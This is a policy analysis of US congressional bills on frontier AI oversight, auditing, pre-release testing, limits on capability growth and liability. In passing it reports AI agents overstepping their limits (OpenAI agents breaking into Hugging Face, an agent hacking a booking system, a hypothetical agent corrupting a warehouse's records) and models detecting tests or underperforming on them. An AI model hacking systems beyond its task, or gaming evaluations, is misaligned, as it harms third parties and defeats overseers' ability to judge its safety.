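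If the organization thinks the plan is still inadequate, the bill does not clearly require the company to do more, and the model can stay on sale. Bad publicity might persuade the company to do more. State attorneys general who had signed up for such reports could also see this one, and attorneys general could sue over violations of the bill. But a company violates the bill by breaking its own framework or refusing to cooperate with auditors, not by having safeguards that an auditor considers weak.

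The fine for most violations is up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The yearly maximum is about a fifth of average yearly revenue for a company that barely qualifies as very large, but about 0.1% for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A prosecutor could multiply the fine by finding several violations, but the richest developers could still afford to pay.

The government has much more power if the danger is imminent. A verification organization that finds imminent danger must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the company to stop developing, using or releasing the model for up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this when there is no time. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order carries a penalty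 of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A Secretary who wanted to act early could argue that a risk is present as soon as it is foreseeable and material, even if the disaster might be years away. The company would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. If the courts agreed with the company, the government could not stop a dangerous model that was not about to hurt anyone.

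The Secretary, whom Trump can remove at will until January 2029, is also free not to issue an emergency order. The bill makes that order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so no other department could step in on those grounds if the Secretary refused to act.

### Doubts about the auditors and their overseer

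Under the July text, a developer chooses and pays its own verification organization. An auditor that keeps finding serious faults may lose the client, and only a handful of companies are big enough to need an auditor under the bill. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), an opinion piece for accountants, Jim Germer calls the bill a meaningful step forward but doubts that its verification is truly independent.

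Germer also wants developers to keep records as they go, because otherwise "oversight begins too late". An auditor examining in August why a company judged a model safe in April needs to see what people knew in April. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and supporting material for at least five years, but it doesn't specify what they must record while building and testing a model.

The bill has some safeguards against lenient auditors. The annual compliance auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. A verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its license if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had warned about the fault and the developer ignored its advice. Losing the license would probably put the organization out of business, so the penalty is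 a real deterrent. But the penalty applies only after something has gone wrong, which could be too late for a catastrophic risk.

People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only over a death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct, not just negligence. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would insure auditors against a disaster on that scale, so nobody would take the job. That is a serious worry, but Congress could have capped damages and still left auditors liable for negligence.

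Employees can sometimes see problems that auditors miss. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill gives them no way to report a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized this gap in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The sponsors kept only the parts of the draft that fall under commerce policy, and employee protections usually go through a different committee, which may be why they were dropped. This is still one of the bill's worst omissions, given how much of the pressure on Congress in September came from current and former employees of AI companies.

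The July bill also gives little detail about who would run all this. It assigns the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position it creates in a single line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the text never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already evaluates AI models. The June draft gave most of these responsibilities to CAISI's director. According to the post, CAISI is unlikely to function well in the near future, but a new office would probably do no better.

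Under secretaries normally need the Senate's approval. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this one alone, so a Democratic Senate would have no vote on the person who writes the rules and licenses the auditors. That person could also delay the most important part of the bill, which requires the largest developers to hire a verification organization. Developers must do so within a year of the first suitable license, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing that license. An Under Secretary who disliked the law could write the regulations on time and then reject every applicant as inadequate.

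Even so, many people who work on AI safety praised the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but noted flaws he wanted fixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, thought it much better than the June draft but said that important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these statements, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. The reservations are more informative than the praise because the office had good reason to leave them out.

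### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of what she called her updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full bill text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Nobody can check how the new powers would work until that text is released. The July version is still the one before Congress, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version will lapse on 3 January, so the revisions matter mainly as a guide to what Trahan will introduce in the new Congress.

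Her revisions deal with several of the July bill's weaknesses. The government would assign evaluators to developers, and the evaluators would have guaranteed access. The government could order a company to correct a specific fault. Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents, and an Office of AI Security would run the system. Federal rules would become a minimum that states could exceed.

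The power to order corrections may be the most useful change. Under the July bill, the government can suspend a model in an emergency or fine a company for breaking the rules, but it can do little about an ordinary unsafe practice. The new power would let it order the company in the example above to improve its monitoring while customers kept using the model. Officials would probably be more willing to do that than to shut down a product with millions of users.

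There is good evidence that assigning auditors can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

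The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would have worked. If developers still paid the evaluators directly, evaluators could still feel some pressure to please them. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than a judgment that a model is safe. And a Commerce Department that wanted to go easy on developers could assign them the most lenient evaluators, so choosing randomly among qualified organizations would be safer than letting an official choose.

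The change on state laws is the one most likely to cost Trahan Republican support. Obernolte argued that the July bill's single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). If states could set stricter rules than the federal ones, developers might face that patchwork anyway. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also praised the July bill for its "coherent federal standard".

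Obernolte is not known to have endorsed the revisions. He and Trahan issued a joint statement as the bill's authors at the start of October, welcoming the White House accord (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), but she released the November summary alone. She may be using the Democrats' victory to open a new negotiation with larger demands. House Democrats can pass her version without Obernolte, but it would need some Republican votes in the Senate. A compromise might let states exceed the federal rules for a few years while the audits get started, then replace state laws once the federal system is shown to work. That would address the objection about timing and eventually give companies a single standard.

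### What the AI companies want

AI companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord, but they have been less willing to let the government punish them for a bad audit. The Washington Examiner reported that many in the industry have also wanted Congress to override state laws so that they don't have to comply with different rules in each state.

Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and a super PAC backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman opposed him there. The July FRONTIER Act would override the RAISE Act but require outside audits nationwide. This would give Brockman's side what it wants on state laws and give Bores the outside reviews that the original version of his bill required. Brockman's donations are personal, so they are only weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept.

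Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is better evidence of what the company wants. Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

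The advocates were right about the licenses. If anyone can call themselves an evaluator, a company can look for a friendly one, and the government has no license to take away when an evaluator does poor work. The July bill has a milder version of this problem, because developers have to choose from organizations the government has approved.

The court requirement is easier to defend. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model without a court's approval, and the company can later challenge the final order in court. A Secretary could abuse that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president, and a judge would be a useful check. But preparing a case takes time, and a model that was helping someone make a weapon could cause harm before the hearing. A better rule would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within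 days. The July bill instead generally bars courts from reviewing the first order, which can last 45 days.

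## Government testing and approval in the SAFE AI, MONITOR and Warner bills

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model before any outsider had judged it safe. Several other bills would involve the government before release. The strictest are the SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, by Sen. Adam Schiff of California. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has written two milder bills. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test the models.

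The SAFE AI Act is not yet formally a bill and has no number. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The terms may still change. When the outline came out, Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice. Schiff's office announced on 3 December that he was introducing the MONITOR Act, in a release also carried by Targeted News Service. All pending bills lapse a month after that, so Schiff will have to introduce it again in January.

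The SAFE AI Act shares its name with another bill, which the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced in July. That bill deals with AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who did not consent.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The Beyer–Jacobs–Maloy bill is called the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

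Testing before internal use matters because a company's own engineers are usually a model's first users. If they start using a model in March, a test in April would still protect the public from a May release, but the model would already have had weeks of access to some of the company's most sensitive systems. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators to see the model in March.

Testing a model requires running it, which can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule requiring earlier tests would not have prevented the break-in by itself. On-site government evaluators might have noticed it sooner than OpenAI did, but only if they could read the records of the agents' actions. The federal standards would therefore need to cover how a company isolates a model during testing, as well as how the model performs.

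The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a good precedent for putting evaluators on site. It keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to the staff. Keeping evaluators independent would be harder at AI companies, which pay far more than the government does, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient. Congress could require a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at companies they have tested, though this would make them harder to recruit.

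The sponsors emphasize different parts of the plan. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and stressed the civil penalties and the emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which comes much later than internal use. She also welcomed the fact that the bill leaves Utah room to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). Maloy may well support both tests, but the test before internal use is a likely concession if the sponsors need more Republican votes.

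### Limits on how fast models improve

The most unusual provision of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its frontier models. Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

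The worry about recursive self-improvement is that evaluators who keep up with AI development at first could soon fall far behind. If people needed 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and each generation then halved the time needed for the next, the following three would take six months, three months and six weeks. The company would have produced four generations in less than two years, and the last would have taken about as long to develop as the 45 days that Warner wants the government to have with a model before its release.

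Real progress may be much less dramatic. AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power, and even a brilliant AI researcher can't make chips arrive sooner. The time between generations could shrink at first and then stop shrinking. But nobody knows where it would stop, which is a fair argument for giving a regulator some way to slow the process.

CAISI could limit capabilities or inputs. To limit capabilities, it would need an agreed measure, such as the length of the programming tasks that a model can usually complete. Suppose a company's current model can complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, and the company's limit lets that figure double every year. A year later, it could use a model that completes 40-hour tasks. If the new model could complete 60-hour tasks, the company would have to hold it back for about another seven months or weaken it.

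A company learns how capable a model is only after training it. If the model exceeded a limit on capability, the company would own an expensive product it could not use, so it would have a strong incentive to make the model do badly on the test. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power for a training run, is easier to plan around and to check, but CAISI would have to tighten it regularly as developers learned to get more from the same computing power. Using both limits would probably work better than relying on either alone.

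CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That seems right, but "meaningful" is hard to define. An engineer who approves 400 experiments a day designed by AI agents is formally in charge of each one but understands almost none of them. A useful rule would have to specify what the person must know before approving an experiment, or how many experiments one person may supervise.

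These limits differ from the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new department was ready. If a company's best model had taken 10^27 operations, the pause would stop it from training a new model with even a hundredth as many. A SAFE limit that let training runs triple every year would allow 3 × 10^27 operations after one year and 9 × 10^27 after two. The pause is meant to end, whereas the SAFE limit could remain in force indefinitely while the company kept building more capable models.

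The SAFE AI Act would also leave it to CAISI to decide whether to require a limit, so the same clause could produce something close to a halt under one administration and have no effect under another. Because companies would specify the limits, the outcome also depends heavily on whether CAISI could reject one that was too generous. People who want AI to slow down would get much less assurance from this than from a pause, but those who think a pause is too crude would find it more attractive, because CAISI could target automated research and leave ordinary product development alone.

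In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Their statement does not show that they would accept limits imposed by the United States alone.

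A smaller bill that responds to the statement, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors by themselves. It sets no limits, but CAISI would need this information to set sensible ones. It would be much easier to pass, and Congress could enact it first without giving up on the rest.

### The 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues, who otherwise consider the act the strongest of the current bills, regard this delay as its biggest problem. A company that releases a major model every four months would release four in that time. In the example above of accelerating research, two generations would be complete.

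The delay also affects which president would enforce the law. If Trump signed the bill on 1 August 2027, most of its measures would take effect on 1 February 2029, twelve days after his successor's inauguration. His administration would have most of the time set aside for writing the standards, and the next one would apply them. That might make him more willing to sign the bill, but a hostile Commerce Department could leave the next administration with very weak standards.

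The Secretary of Commerce could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but for the first 18 months would not have the evaluators' reports that would show when an order was needed. The sponsors could shorten the wait for provisions that don't depend on new testing standards, such as those requiring companies to give evaluators access to models and to report incidents.

### The MONITOR Act

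Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need a license for each advanced model before releasing it. Independent verification organizations, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would evaluate the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to license it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

If the Secretary can only block models, a slow or indifferent department lets them through, but if companies need a license, the department's inaction keeps their models off the market. A lack of staff would therefore hurt the public under a blocking power and companies under a licensing requirement. Companies would press Congress for a deadline after which a license became automatic, and that would largely restore the problem of models being released because the department failed to act.

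The MONITOR Act requires a license only for release, so a company could still do a great deal with an unreleased model without one. The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with the danger that automated research inside a company gets out of control. The MONITOR Act's license may better protect against criminals or terrorists misusing a public product, because nobody outside the company could use the model until an official had taken responsibility for approving it.

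Schiff gave his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that companies and workers in California had been telling him for years about an existential threat to humankind, and that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He considered "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted the law to require them everywhere. The SAFE AI Act follows that idea more literally than his own bill does, because its evaluators would be government employees working inside the companies.

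### Warner's bills and Cruz's objection

Warner's first proposal, in July, was more modest. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The company would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, and the software needed to run it. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this requirement with the voluntary framework set up by the White House's Executive Order 14409.

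The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that could be modified to do so. This would cover a dangerous model even if it was too small to meet a threshold for computing power. The disadvantage is that a company has to judge for itself whether its model qualifies, at least until a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board works out how to test for such abilities. The board would include outside experts, some from AI companies, and people chosen by five parts of the government.

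The most practical part of the bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, test a new model against their own systems three weeks before its public release. They would have a chance to fix any security weaknesses it found before criminals could use it. Three weeks is very little time for a hospital to find and repair faults in its software, but it is better than learning about them on the day of release.

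The NSA would give the company security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, but could not reject a model. A company that failed to provide access would have seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA see it. If it did not, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available.

The fine applies for each day the model is on sale without the NSA's guidance, but the NSA has no deadline for giving it. A company that submitted its model a week late could therefore keep accruing fines until the agency finished its work, while one that submitted on time could ignore the guidance.

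Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release, more than twice as long as in the July bill. Companies would have to report incidents within 30 days, and some incidents within 72 hours. In the July bill, reporting to the government's new database was voluntary.

Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked this bill on 29 September, the day the White House announced its voluntary accord with the AI companies. A single senator can stop a bill by objecting when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Cruz has wanted federal rules mainly to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That aim gives him little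 reason to accept new federal duties for companies unless they come with limits on the states.

The episode is poor evidence of how much support Warner's bill had, because no other senator had to vote on it. Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January but will still be able to object. Democrats will be able to hold a hearing and a committee vote on the bill and schedule it for the full Senate, though Republicans could filibuster it.

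Some Republicans seem open to federal power over AI models, despite Cruz's objection. In early September, senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill that they expected to introduce within days (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft, probably of the same bill, that would have let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm, but it would have overridden state AI laws.

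### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Cruz stopped Warner's bill. The American Institute of Physics's record, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican cosponsors. The bill had very few public supporters when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote on it.

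The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The department would examine a model's training data and weights, have experts attack it to find weaknesses, and help outside organizations evaluate it, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). ObjectSecurity, a security software company, adds that the tests would cover loss of control and foreign adversaries using the model as a weapon, and that some tests could be classified.

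The Energy Department is a sensible choice for some of this work. It runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its staff can check whether a model gives accurate help with building one. A private auditor usually can't, because the correct answers are secret. The department's expertise in persuasion, fraud and biology is less obvious, although some of its laboratories do biological research.

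It is less clear that a model would have to pass the tests. Nextgov describes a ban on selling a system until it meets the program's safety criteria. ObjectSecurity describes a ban on releasing it unless the developer complies with the program's obligations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under the second reading, a developer could comply by handing over everything the department asked for, even if the model did badly. That reading fits the rest of the bill better, because the program would mainly produce advice. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based on the test results.

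The program would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The text of the bill on Congress.wiki includes "potential nationalization" among them. That is a surprising proposal from a conservative Republican, but the bill would only require the department to develop the option. A later Congress would have to decide whether to use it.

### How the testing systems compare

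| Bill | Who tests | When | What a model must meet | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use and before release | Federal safety standards | Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | The conditions for a license | Commerce Department regulator, by refusing a license |
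| Warner's bills | The NSA, in the July bill | With access 21 days before release (July bill) or 45 days (later bill) | No binding standard in the July bill | Nobody in the July bill, if the company gives access on time |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, with outside evaluators | Before release | The duties of the testing program, and possibly its safety criteria | Energy Department, at least if the company does not cooperate |

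The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would both let states keep stronger laws, as would Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, since the Senate's September draft would have overridden state laws. But Democrats wrote two of these bills without a Republican, after winning both chambers. The shift may therefore reflect who is writing the bills more than Republicans changing their minds. Maloy is the exception, but one member is weak evidence of a wider change among Republicans.

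The SAFE AI Act has the strongest powers of the four, because its tests would come earliest and the government would run them itself. Its weakness is that so much depends on officials choosing to act. A good compromise would combine its early tests with the MONITOR Act's license, at least for models that an evaluator had already flagged as dangerous. The government would then have to decide on those models, and the company could release the rest on schedule.

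### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about approval before release is delay. If a company would otherwise release a new model every four months, a 45-day wait takes up more than a third of that time. The delay could be much shorter, because companies already test models before releasing them and the government could run its tests at the same time. Evaluators already stationed at the company could start even earlier, so the SAFE AI Act might delay a release less than a license requirement would.

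Delay is more worrying when a company is trying to fix a dangerous fault. Companies update their models often, and if each update counted as a new model, the fix would have to wait for approval like any other release. Congress should exempt urgent safety fixes and let the government check them afterward. Congress would also need to set how much a model can change before it requires a new test, or companies will describe every new model as an update.

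A more serious difficulty is that the government may not have enough people who can do the work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, considers a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but give it no power to block them. Developers could release their models if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that the tests would matter only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

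Government testing may need fewer people than it seems. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. If each developer released four models a year, and a team of eight needed six weeks to test each model, three teams, or 24 people, could do all the work. But companies use many more versions of a model internally than they release. If the SAFE AI Act required ten times as many tests, CAISI would need about 200 people with skills that AI companies pay extremely well for.

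So the reply is convincing for tests before release and less so for tests before internal use. CAISI could reduce its workload by testing only versions clearly more capable than the last one it had seen. Congress could also let CAISI pay more than normal government salaries, as it has done for some financial regulators. Without such changes, the embedded evaluators might mostly watch the company's own staff run the tests, though even that would be better than reading about the results afterward.

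Some people will object to how much power the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department, which would write the standards, run the tests and decide whether a company could sell its product. Because the department's job is also to promote American business, it could be reluctant to stop a model that was earning a lot of money. Officials could also abuse this power for political ends, as they could the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Delaying approval by a few weeks at a critical time would severely punish a company.

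The sponsors promise "due process" for companies, which could limit that abuse. It would do little about a department that was reluctant to act, because courts can review an order to stop a model more easily than a failure to issue one. Under Warner's July bill, five parts of the government would choose members of the board, making it harder for one person to control but slower to act. It would therefore be better at writing standards than at deciding quickly what to do about a dangerous model. Congress could give those two jobs to different bodies.

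I expect engineers to object most strongly that the standards don't exist yet. Inspectors know how much weight a bridge should carry, but nobody has a comparable figure for the acceptable likelihood that a model will deceive its users, or an agreed way to measure it. Some models can also detect tests and behave better during them. A model could pass every test and still be dangerous, and the government's approval might then make customers less careful.

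Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would start with testing and have the Energy Department recommend permanent rules based on the results. Warner's July bill would have its board determine which abilities are dangerous and periodically revise its methods. The SAFE AI Act would have the government write binding standards. This is the best reason for the 18-month wait, but it does not justify waiting that long for access and incident reports.

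Standards for weapons and hacking could be ready much sooner than standards for loss of control. Experts can already check whether a model gives a beginner useful help with making a weapon, or whether it can break into a well-defended network. They find it much harder to check whether a model would try to escape human control if it had the chance. Congress could require the weapons and hacking standards within a few months and, until there are good tests for loss of control, rely on limiting what a new model can access inside the company developing it.

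## Liability for harm caused by AI products

Liability law decides who pays after an AI model hurts someone, whereas testing is meant to catch the danger beforehand. The prospect of paying may also make developers more careful. Liability is the one form of AI regulation that senior figures around Trump say they favor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, think existing law is sufficient (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Trahan, Hawley and Sen. Dick Durbin of Illinois think existing law leaves too many victims with nobody to sue, and all three have drafted bills.

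### What present law leaves open

No federal statute sets out when an AI company must pay for harm its models cause, so victims rely mostly on state tort law, the rules about who must compensate whom for an injury. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a victim has to show what the company should have done differently. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Victims usually prove this by pointing to a safer design the company could have used.

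Strict liability generally applies to products but not services, so it matters which one a chatbot is. A chatbot resembles a service because it runs on the company's own computers and changes every few weeks. But it also resembles a product such as a car, because millions of people use the same one and none of them can negotiate its design. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data, so a court may struggle to say which design it is judging.

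A company can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, or invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 covers only material that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the law probably doesn't apply, though a company would have a better case when the chatbot merely quotes a web page. Arguing that the answers are the company's own protected speech also makes it harder to argue that someone else provided them.

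*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares liability for AI output to the old distinction between a phone company, which isn't responsible for what callers say, and a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. In June a German court treated Google like a newspaper and held it liable for its AI search summaries, although Google argued that users could check them. American courts don't have to follow that ruling, but an American plaintiff could also argue that a company is responsible for what its AI writes.

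### Garcia and the suits against OpenAI

The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

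The ruling decided less than its publicity suggested. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether the law could give her a remedy. No jury decided whether the design was defective, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Settlements set no precedent, and companies have good reason to settle the strongest cases against them and fight the weak ones, so the law could stay uncertain for years.

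Many of the newer suits are against OpenAI. By August it faced a dozen private suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI providers, thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can handle many such cases while Washington is deadlocked.

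Consumer-protection law may be the easier route. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, and a plaintiff can sue over it without having to prove that a chatbot is a product. But this works only if the company made misleading claims about its chatbot.

### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

The chatbot lawsuits mostly concern people who used the product, but an agent can also harm someone who has never dealt with its developer. Axios reports that an Australian man asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class.

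Suppose a furniture shop asks an AI agent to find out when a warehouse can take a delivery. The warehouse's website doesn't say, so the agent exploits a security flaw to get into the booking system and corrupts the records. The warehouse, a small corporation, has to close for two days and loses $500,000. The developer didn't train the agent to do this, and the shop didn't ask for it.

If a person had committed the break-in, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, would let prosecutors bring charges and let the warehouse sue. But the act requires intent, and nobody at the shop or the developer intended the break-in. The agent isn't a person in law. The act also expressly rules out suits under it over negligently designed software. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent could do something that would be a crime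 for a person and leave nobody liable.

If a shop employee had done this in the course of work, the shop might have had to pay even if its managers were careful, because employers are liable for such wrongs. But the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this rule applies only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The institute proposes giving agents such duties so that courts could hold the people behind them responsible.

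The warehouse's best option today is probably a negligence suit. To win against the developer, it would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for break-ins or restricted the agent more tightly, and that this would have prevented the loss. That is difficult because the industry still has few settled safety practices to compare the developer's with. To win against the shop, the warehouse would have to show that a reasonable business would have supervised the agent more closely, but a shop that used a popular product as advertised has a good defense.

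The developer also holds most of the evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes rule without it. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the incident itself. The same inference seems fair if an AI product breaks into a warehouse's computers to check a delivery slot.

Even if the warehouse proved negligence, it might not recover damages for its lost business. Many states don't allow negligence suits over financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and it is unclear whether corrupted records count as damaged property.

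California's AB 316 bars companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took ordinary care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The foreseeability argument gets weaker with every incident that companies disclose. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that about 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. After that attack, no developer can plausibly claim to be surprised that agents hack. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack.

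### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Durbin argued that "allowing victims to sue" would force companies to design for safety, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate) would let a victim win against a developer in any of four ways. The victim could prove that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an explicit promise about the system. The victim could also win by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer had been careful.

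Several of the bill's provisions would help a claim over the break-in. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so the developer couldn't argue that it never designed the hacking. It covers financial injury, which would include lost business. It would also let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, much as Lior suggests.

But the warehouse that lost $500,000 may not be able to sue under the bill, although a forklift driver who lost two days' pay could. The section on who can sue lists individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A corporation isn't normally an "individual", and an attorney general could collect damages only on behalf of individuals. The omission of corporations looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill also mentions harm to businesses and defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation.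 Whoever reintroduces the bill could fix it by changing one word.

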